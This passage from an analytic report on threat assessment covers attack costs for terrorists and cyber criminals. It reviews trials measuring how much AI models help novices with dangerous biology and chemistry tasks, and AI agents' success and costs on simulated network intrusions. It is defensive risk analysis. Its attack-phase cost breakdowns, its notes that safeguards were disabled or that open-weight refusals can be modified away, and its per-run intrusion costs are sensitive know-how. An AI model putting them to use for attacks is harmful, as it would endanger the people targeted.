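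If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, an analyst who prunes on money alone will keep many paths that rich but disorganised groups couldn't complete, and will discard paths open to skilled people with little money, as in the case of the letters. A fall in the price of equipment will change little, because equipment was never the bottleneck. If technology has lowered the barriers, the analyst can no longer rely on a lack of know-how to stop the rich groups. Paths that other analysts cut because adversaries lacked the skill also need rechecking, even if no adversary's budget has grown.

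### What ordinary plots cost

Most terrorist plots are cheap. Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, used court documents and media reports to study 40 cells that had plotted attacks in Western Europe. Half financed themselves entirely, and the most common source of money was members' salaries and savings. One in four received funds from international terrorist groups.

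More than 75% of the plots from 1994 to 2013 cost less than $10,000, according to the summary of Oftedal's work in *Le financement du terrorisme* (2018), published by IEMed, a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona. IEMed puts the cost of the 2004 Madrid train bombings at $10,000 and the 2005 London bombings at about $14,000. The bombers killed about 190 people in Madrid and 52 in London, far more than Aum killed on the Tokyo subway after spending millions.

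These figures record what the plotters spent on the attacks they chose, so $10,000 may not be a typical terrorist's budget. Someone planning a cheap attack has no reason to raise more than it costs, and the same people might have been able to raise much more for a more expensive plan.

The cell may also have an organisation behind it. International Reports' *The Globalisation of Terrorism* (2016) contrasts the cheap, locally funded attacks that Islamic State inspired in the West with the hundreds of millions of dollars a year the group needed in the Middle East. The US government estimated in 2015 that the group was earning $500 million a year from illicit oil. A year of that income would pay for 50,000 plots at $10,000 each, or for Aum's entire biological programme 50 times over. Most of the money was committed to fighting a war and running a territory, but an analyst can't assume that all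 of it was.

Oftedal's 40 cells are also the wrong sample for this purpose. They are a reasonable guide to the next ordinary plot, but a catastrophic attempt is more likely to come from an unusual group. With a limit of $10,000, an analyst would have discarded both Aum's biological programme, which cost about a thousand times as much, and its chemical programme. Discarding the biological programme would have been harmless because its attacks failed, but the chemical programme produced sarin that killed people.

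### WannaCry and inherited tools

An attacker can also acquire a capability that somebody else paid to develop. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools that security researchers widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. One exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had released a fix for a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed the fix.

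Four weeks after the leak, somebody used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

The people behind WannaCry could download the tool for free, whatever it had cost to develop. An analyst who compared their budget with the development cost would have been using the wrong price. In an attack tree, developing a tool, buying one, stealing one and downloading a leaked one are alternatives under an OR, and the cheapest available alternative sets the cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool costs $2 million to develop or $200,000 to buy. An adversary with $50,000 can afford neither, so the analyst discards the path. The day after a leak, the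 tool costs nothing and the adversary can afford the path. A forecast that assumes costs fall gradually would miss this sudden drop.

If the governments' attribution is correct, WannaCry is an imperfect example of a weak attacker gaining strength, since a state might have been able to develop or buy a similar tool. An assessment using the profile of a well-funded state programme would have kept this attack path. But the leak made the tool available to everyone, and ordinary criminals used it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. They may have been able to afford this only because they paid less for the tool than it cost to develop.

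Obtaining a leaked tool can remove one bottleneck for attackers without fixing their other weaknesses. WannaCry's developers used a leaked exploit, but they left in a mechanism that let a security researcher halt the malware's spread within hours, and they collected very little ransom for an attack of that size.

Open-weight AI models raise the same pricing problem without any theft. A company may spend many millions of dollars training a model that an adversary can then download for free, so the training cost doesn't show who can use it. The adversary still has to pay for the computing power to run the model, and that is the cost to compare with its budget.

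### What the record leaves out

Aum's biological attacks went unnoticed at the time. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Even then, Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical programme, because that programme had caused the casualties. According to Bleek, nobody appears to have questioned the key members in detail about the biological work until Danzig's team interviewed them, and that team still found gaps in the story.

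If the cult had given up after its biological failures, researchers might never have learned of them. Other groups may have failed without being noticed. If so, the known cases overstate the share of attempts that succeed but understate how many people are willing to try. The second error matters more if technology makes success easier. Suppose two attempts are on record and eight others went unnoticed. If a new tool had given each attempt a 20% chance of success, an analyst using only the recorded attempts would expect 0.4 successes, but the correct figure would be two.

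Commentators have drawn very different conclusions from so few cases. After Aum and the anthrax letters, several prominent figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those predictions roughly 25 years after Aum was active. The predictions were too confident, but the absence of such an attack is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

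The absence of past attacks is weak evidence that the annual risk is very low. Suppose that no terrorist group has carried out a mass-casualty biological attack in 30 years, and that the chance of one is the same every year. The probability of such a record is about 4% if the annual chance is 10%, 55% if it is 2%, and almost 100% if it is one in a million. The record is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk of 10% but barely helps to distinguish 1% from one in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million, the limit for the catastrophic path in the earlier example, would take about three million years without an attack.

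## Controlled trials of AI help in biology and chemistry

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI models help people by comparing how well people do the same task with and without a model. The results are the most direct evidence available about R_max, the largest reduction that AI could plausibly make in what an attack requires.

### What a trial measures

In a controlled trial, one group can use an AI model and the control group usually has only the internet. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, any large difference in results is probably due to the model. This difference is called the model's uplift, though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

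Trials give everyone the same time and equipment and report how many people succeeded, how accurate their answers were or how long they took. The soundness test for a resource estimate requires knowing the fewest resources with which anyone could succeed, which these trials don't measure.

Success rates can be roughly converted into costs. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $10,000 (an invented figure) and 5% of attempts succeed. A success then costs $200,000 on average. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the average falls to about $143,000. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often wrong because someone who fails for lack of ability will probably fail again. In that case, the success rate is better read as the share of people who can do the task in the time allowed.

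### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological science. The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled a demanding virology procedure, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, but nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

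The researchers assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Very few did, and both groups performed far worse than the researchers and a separate panel of forecasters had expected.

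| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping living cells growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

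After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. For the whole core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so it would be wrong to assume that the per-task gain multiplies across three tasks.

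The control group's result also matters for pruning, because an analyst might have rated these novices as too unskilled for the core sequence, yet five of them completed it in eight weeks without AI. This shows that novices vary widely in ability and that some can do work the typical novice can't. The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, since participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project.

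### Why "no significant difference" doesn't justify a cut

A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely if AI made no difference. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, particularly when few people in either group succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In this trial, that would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting it would have required roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

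For pruning, the upper end of the interval is more useful than the finding of "no significant difference", because analysts can convert it to a cost and compare that with an adversary's budget. Suppose a path costs at least $200,000 without AI. Under the rough conversion from success rates to costs, the upper limit of 2.62 would lower that minimum to about $76,000. The trial therefore supports cutting the path for an adversary with $30,000, but the analyst should keep it for one with $100,000, who could afford it.

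There is still a 2.5% chance that the true effect is larger than the upper limit, which is a lot when the path could cause a catastrophe. The limit also applies only to the average effect on these novices, using mid-2025 models over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. The results also don't cover an adversary with a year to spare.

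### Novices on written tasks

People did much better with AI in a study by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. (This is not the Zhang whose adversary profiles are discussed earlier.) Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer design and coding tasks, and most attempted only one.

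Accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for novices with it, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The headline finding is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but its 95% interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. An odds ratio here is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. The 3.4 figure is the one to compare with the 1.42 from the laboratory trial, and it is more than twice as large.

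Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI still got nearly three in four questions wrong, and they often couldn't tell which ones. When they said they were completely certain, they were correct about 45% of the time.

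AI didn't help on one task, a long virology design problem, where novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed much of AI's advantage. An accidental omission from the instructions makes the result less reliable, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, AI helps novices partly by finding the right source, which is less useful when they already have it.

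Most novices didn't use the models to their full ability. On one molecular biology test, people with AI scored 25%, while the best model working alone scored 49%. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the help novices obtained, which may be well below what the models could have provided. Safeguards don't seem to have been the main obstacle, since about 90% of the people using AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

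### Why the written and hands-on results differ

The obvious explanation, which some evidence supports, is that a model can supply information but not manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

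But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation neatly. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the control group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. In a DNA assembly task, the models had to analyse sequences and recommend materials, which is largely desk work, but they often gave wrong answers. People with AI asked for the correct materials no more often than people without it.

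How long a pruning decision stays valid depends partly on what the bottleneck was. Better models might change little if it was manual skill, but a bottleneck caused by the models' own errors could disappear with the next generation. The trial can't completely separate the two explanations, but model errors were clearly a bottleneck in at least one of the tasks, so an analyst shouldn't treat the whole gap between written and laboratory results as permanent.

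Novices may also not know what to ask. Experts write the questions in most biology tests and include the technical terms and details a model needs. A beginner with a failing experiment has to notice what has gone wrong and describe it before a model can help.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows a similar gap between the test scores of Beam, an open-weight model, and the performance of novices using it. Beam correctly answered 61% of 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, about twice the score of the median expert. Reflection AI then gave ten people with no science background five hours to write a plan for a difficult virology project using only Beam, and nine scored zero. Refusals may account for some of this, because Beam declined about 65% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test. Since people who download Beam can modify it, low scores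 caused by refusals offer little reassurance.

Some researchers think the laboratory trial understates the danger. According to an analysis described by Chan and colleagues, people exaggerate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and current models can accurately guide a user through a difficult piece of virology. Accurate guidance doesn't guarantee that a beginner could follow it, but it suggests that newer models make fewer of the errors that held back participants in Hong and colleagues' trial. Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system that carried out routine cell culture about as well as people do.

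### Planning trials and the evidence on chemistry

Before the laboratory trials, researchers mostly asked people to write plans. In a 2024 exercise, RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time). The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because its models dated from the summer of 2023 and, with only 15 teams, it could have missed a large effect.

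A much larger planning study covers chemistry as well as biology. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model for Amazon with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants in the chemical and biological parts had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the field. They planned an attack for a fictional lone attacker with $7,500, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

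Some participants used the model from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts who didn't know which plans involved AI rated each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

| | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 137 | 139 |
| Model's instructions rated expert-level | 69% | 19% |
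| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon, with AI | 11% | 7% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties, with AI | 11% | 2.6% |
| "Material uplift" found | No | No |

The two estimated chances are the lowest of several average ratings, so ratings from other experts or for other versions of the plans were higher. In chemistry, the estimated chance of mass casualties exceeded a benchmark that Gupta and colleagues had based on the success rate of past attempts. The model also improved the non-scientific parts of some revised chemical plans, but not by enough to count as material uplift overall.

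The definition of material uplift is strict. An improvement must be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, equal at least 10% of the scale, and appear both when people write a plan with the model and when they revise an existing one. These rules guard against false alarms, which is sensible for a company checking whether it has found a real effect, but an analyst deciding whether to discard a path has to worry more about missing one.

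The 10% requirement is particularly unsuitable for rare catastrophes. If AI raised the chance of mass casualties from 1% to 5%, the risk would be five times as high, but the increase would be only four percentage points and wouldn't count. In the biological study, at least one set of ratings put the average chance with AI at 2.6%. On that measure, the model could not have met the requirement even if every plan written without it had scored zero.

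The rest of the public evidence on chemistry is thin. Reflection AI evaluated Beam with 408 multiple-choice questions and an outside evaluation, but ran no trial with people. Beam answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 78% for the best open-weight model tested and 25% expected from guessing. The questions test background knowledge, so the scores don't measure how much a model would reduce the cost or difficulty of a task. Chan and colleagues describe two research systems built on GPT-4, ChemCrow and Coscientist, that planned and ran ordinary chemical reactions on automated equipment. Specialists built these systems, so the demonstrations don't show what a novice could do.

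There appears to be no published laboratory trial for chemistry comparable to Hong and colleagues'. Borrowing the figure of 2.62 from biology would be risky, because the skills and bottlenecks are different. Without a chemical estimate of R_max, an analyst can safely discard a chemical path only if something that AI doesn't affect already puts it out of reach. Aum Shinrikyo's attacks are a reason to be careful about assuming a chemical path is out of reach, since the cult's chemical programme killed people while its biological one failed.

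### The missing evidence on trained people

Almost all of these trials tested beginners, but someone with training needs less help to become dangerous. Suppose a path requires a skill rating of 6 and a model adds one point to anyone's rating. People rated 5 can complete the path with the model's help, but novices rated 2 still can't. A trial of novices alone would have no successes with or without AI, and researchers might report that the model made no difference.

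Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts in the field itself probably gain mostly speed and help with troubleshooting.

Written tests offer limited evidence that AI helps people plan biological attacks. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people in 2024, accuracy improved by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for biologists with PhDs and by 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, 33 biologists with PhD-level training wrote plans for a fictional biological catastrophe. Those with AI averaged 64% of the available marks, significantly more than the 37% averaged by those with only the internet. Graders didn't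 consider even the best plans fully workable.

No public laboratory trial seems to have tested AI help for trained biologists, which is probably the most serious gap in this evidence. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to the publication worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Very few trained people want to hurt anyone, but that is a judgement about motivation, so it can't justify pruning a threat on resource grounds.

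An analyst should therefore apply the novice trials only to a profile that excludes trained people. This rules out even a small group if it could include one biology graduate.

### Problems with the method

Even a well-run trial can be hard to interpret. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies in biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour. They describe a tension between experiments, which usually assume a stable treatment and a clean comparison, and AI systems, which keep changing.

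The laboratory trial illustrates several of these concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during its eight weeks, so the treatment changed partway through. The researchers had to block AI summaries in search engines to keep the control group free of AI, which makes that group less like ordinary internet users today. Four people in the group still reported using AI tools occasionally. Participants' skill with models also varied greatly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

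Paskov and colleagues found that practitioners are developing shared libraries of tasks and keeping fixed versions of the systems they test. Both practices would make it easier to repeat a trial with a newer model and see what had changed. Differences between trials can now come from the tasks, the people or the models, so Chan and colleagues advise against comparing the trials' estimates directly.

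One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". That seems unfair to Hong and colleagues, who assigned participants at random and registered their main measure in advance, but it better describes some of the smaller developer tests.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot with ten people, argues that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes what people do instead of trying to establish with a statistical test whether uplift occurred. Its argument depends partly on the claim that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Someone deciding whether to discard a path does need one, so description can't replace numbers in that decision. Description can still help identify the bottleneck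 step, as the records of failed attempts did for DNA assembly in the larger trial.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that developers report separate scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together, each with its uncertainty. Separate scores would help with pruning because a model alone often outperforms a novice using it. An adversary who simply followed the model's advice might do better than the average participant, so an estimate of R_max should allow for that.

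### What developers have concluded

AI companies use tests like these to decide which safeguards a model needs, and their conclusions have become more cautious. According to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it applied stronger protections but said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

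Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, as reached, but not the higher one, CB-2. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds, so an analyst who discards a path because such people lack the knowledge is making an assumption that Anthropic no longer makes. A model that falls short of CB-2 because it cannot replace a world-leading specialist can still save a skilled team a great deal of time.

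Reflection AI rated Beam's biological and chemical risks as "Limited", meaning that the model makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models, which anyone can already download. The company's trial made the same kind of comparison, between the ten people who used Beam and ten who used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

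The trial can't establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because no one in it worked without AI for comparison. Twenty participants are also too few to show how often someone might do as well as the one who scored 56. That score matters more than the medians because the soundness test depends on the most capable member of a class.

Comparing each model only with its rivals also means there is no fixed baseline like the one Anthropic uses for CB-2. If each release made a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, ten releases would make success about 2.6 times as likely. A rating of "Limited" may be a reasonable basis for deciding whether to release one more model, but it doesn't show that an attack is out of a novice's reach, because the rival models may already have brought it within reach.

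## Measured costs of cyberattack tasks done by AI agents

In cyber, an AI agent (a model that can run software tools and react to the results) can do much of the work itself, whereas the biology and chemistry trials relied on a person to understand a model's advice and act on it. Evaluators can run an agent repeatedly in a practice network, see how often it succeeds, and get the time taken and the computing cost from their logs. These measurements are closer to what the soundness test needs than anything a laboratory trial produces.

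As with the laboratory trials, dividing the price of a run by the success rate gives a rough price per success. A real attacker also has expenses beyond computing, such as getting into the network.

### Attacks that don't pay

Security researchers were using costs to rule out attacks long before AI agents existed. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley ask why most internet users seem to come to no harm despite weak defences. They argue that someone who attacks people en masse has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a user's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

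Suppose (with invented numbers) that a dog's name opens one account in 1,000 and that each account yields $500. A name is then worth 50 cents on average. An attacker who targets a million users loses $4.5 million if finding each name takes $5 of labour, but profits by $400,000 if it costs 10 cents.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, concludes that defending against every possible attack makes sense in high-assurance settings but not against financially motivated crime on the internet. This prunes threats by profit, as in Schneier's safe example. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that some attacks cost almost the same however many people they reach, while others take effort for each victim. Attackers who make that effort need victims worth much more than average, so they mostly leave ordinary people alone.

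Cheap AI labour weakens this reassurance. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a weakness and building the attack

Criminals have mostly ignored software with few users. Such software is easier to attack, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, a product with a thousandth of the users doesn't cost a thousandth as much to attack. In this invented example, AI can't yet help with a well-protected popular product but can find simple flaws in a niche one:

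| | Popular product | Niche product |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Profit at $2 per victim | $2,000,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost with human labour | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Value with human labour | $1,600,000 | −$16,000 |
| Cost with AI | $400,000 | $500 |
| Value with AI | $1,600,000 | $3,500 |

An analyst could rule out the niche product as a target for criminals if the attack needed human labour, but AI makes it worth attacking. Together, 1,000 products like it would be worth $3.5 million, more than twice as much as the popular one.

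An AI agent can be useful to an attacker even if it is unreliable. Carlini and colleagues note that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. But AI isn't always cheaper than conventional software. When they searched half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron for sensitive data, conventional software cost $1.50 and the cheapest language models cost about $60 to $100. A language model found roughly twice as many passwords, so using one was worthwhile only if the additional passwords were worth more than the extra cost.

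The formula leaves out harm to third parties, which can be great even when the attacker's motive is profit. For example, a small water company may be worth very little to a criminal, but an attack on it could still hurt many people.

### Which steps account for the cost

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much AI reduces the cost of each part of an attack. The Google DeepMind team based its method on how statisticians measure inflation, by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Its basket contains seven types of attack, chosen after reviewing more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. For each type, the team looks for the bottlenecks, tests models on those steps, and aims to combine the savings into one score per model.

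To check the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts, who test defences by attacking them, what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including WannaCry, without AI. The experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each phase, assuming an attacker with the median skill of a Google cyber expert. Rodriguez and colleagues priced the work at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total.

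| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 36% | 9 |
| Studying the target | 19% | 7 |
| Achieving the final goal | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% | 4 |
| Delivering the attack | 8% | 4 |
| Controlling compromised machines | 6% | 3 |
| Installing software | 3% | 2 |

These shares limit how much AI can save if it helps with only part of an attack. If a model made preparing the tools free and changed nothing else, the average cost of an attack would fall to 64% of its original level, a factor of about 1.6. Making the three most expensive phases free would reduce the cost by a factor of less than four. To justify an R_max of 10, an analyst would have to think that AI could help with nearly every part of an attack.

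Costs differ widely between attacks. The final phase cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 on average excluding the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. An analyst should therefore use the shares for the specific path being assessed where possible. The soundness test requires the minimum that a sophisticated attacker might need. The experts estimated this minimum too, but Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the shares from the initial estimates.

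The framework is more useful now than its first results, which come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model that solved 11 of 50 challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI mainly made attackers faster and more productive. Their results are also mostly success rates, which don't measure how much the model lowers the cost of an attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11% of the challenges in studying a target, which might make that phase slightly or much cheaper, depending on how the attacker uses the model.

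### The price of a simulated attack

Testing whole attacks avoids adding up savings phase by phase. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

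AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack. In April 2026 it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May and, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, was the first to complete every simulation AISI had. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. If the success rate did double and the cost per run stayed the same, the average price of a finished attack halved.

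Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Claude Mythos' abilities, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Similar scores don't show that either model is weak. GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22 steps on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

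AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, and didn't give a dollar price for Mythos Preview. A run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, which on average got only halfway through the attack. Twenty hours of expert work costs about $5,000, based on the salary Rodriguez and colleagues assume and 2,000 working hours a year. If a run with Mythos Preview cost ten times as much as one with Opus 4.6, a finished attack would cost about $2,800 at the April success rate and $1,400 at the May rate, both well below the cost of the expert's work.

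Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expects that it would get further with more tokens. An attacker who lacks the skill to improve the agent can therefore pay for longer runs instead, which is another reason to assess skill and money together.

By December 2026, AISI had results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. The run counts below are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6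 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the costs and times are from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

Twelve successes in a row make a success rate below about 74% unlikely under the test conditions, though the model could still fail sometimes. The computing cost is also small compared with most adversary budgets. An attacker in RAND's second tier, one skilled person with up to $10,000, could pay for up to 59 median runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, which is the entire budget of Ingoldsby's juvenile burglar.

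These figures don't give R_max directly. AISI spent five months building the range, but a person might need more or less time to break into it, so the build time can't serve as the cost without AI. For a simple affordability test, however, the analyst can use the measured cost with AI instead of the ratio, provided it covers the whole path.

### What the simulations leave out

It doesn't cover the whole path. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had no person or AI to investigate alerts and remove the intruder.

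Leaving out defenders changes the consequences of a failed attempt as well as the success rate. Suppose that a run costs $168 and that defenders on a real network would stop 95% of attempts. If failed attempts had no other consequences, a success would cost $3,360 on average, which many criminals could afford. But defenders who notice an attempt may fix the weakness, watch more closely or call the police, so later attempts would be less likely to work and the attacker might not get many of them. Dividing the cost of a run by the success rate would therefore underestimate the cost of a successful attack.

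The models also began from a better position than most attackers. AISI gave them a connection to the network but no login details, and a configuration error let them reach internal systems it had meant to protect. An attacker would first have to gain that access. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so someone using the public versions would need a way to get equivalent help. In an attack tree, these are further steps under an AND node, so an adversary who can't complete them wouldn't benefit from a $168 run.

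Help Net Security lists other differences between Zero Energy and a typical company. Zero Energy was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the outdated systems that accumulate in a large organisation. One standard security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The goal was also narrow, so the test didn't measure whether a model could use control of a network to cause serious physical or economic damage.

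Some of the omissions make the results underestimate what an attacker could do. A person guiding the agent, better supporting software or a larger budget might each help, and AISI didn't measure how much the models could assist a human attacker. Old systems may be easier to break into than new ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He also cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

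An analyst shouldn't use results from a cyber range without defenders to predict how many attacks would succeed. Those results also can't show that defenders stop AI agents, and the analyst would need evidence of that before discarding an attack path on the assumption that defenders would block it. For a poorly monitored organisation, computing cost is probably no longer a reason to discard this kind of path.

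### How fast the costs are changing

AISI measures progress partly by the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish alone, counted in the time a human would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't say whether their results were part of a new, faster trend.

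Estimates of how fast prices fall disagree even more. The comparisons below each match a newer model with an older one that does the same work at least as well:

| Older and newer model | Task | Fall in price | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini | Finding sensitive data in emails | 100-fold | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks both always solve | 2.5-fold | 4 months |
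| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber tasks both always solve | 45-fold | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 2.6-fold | Under 3 months |

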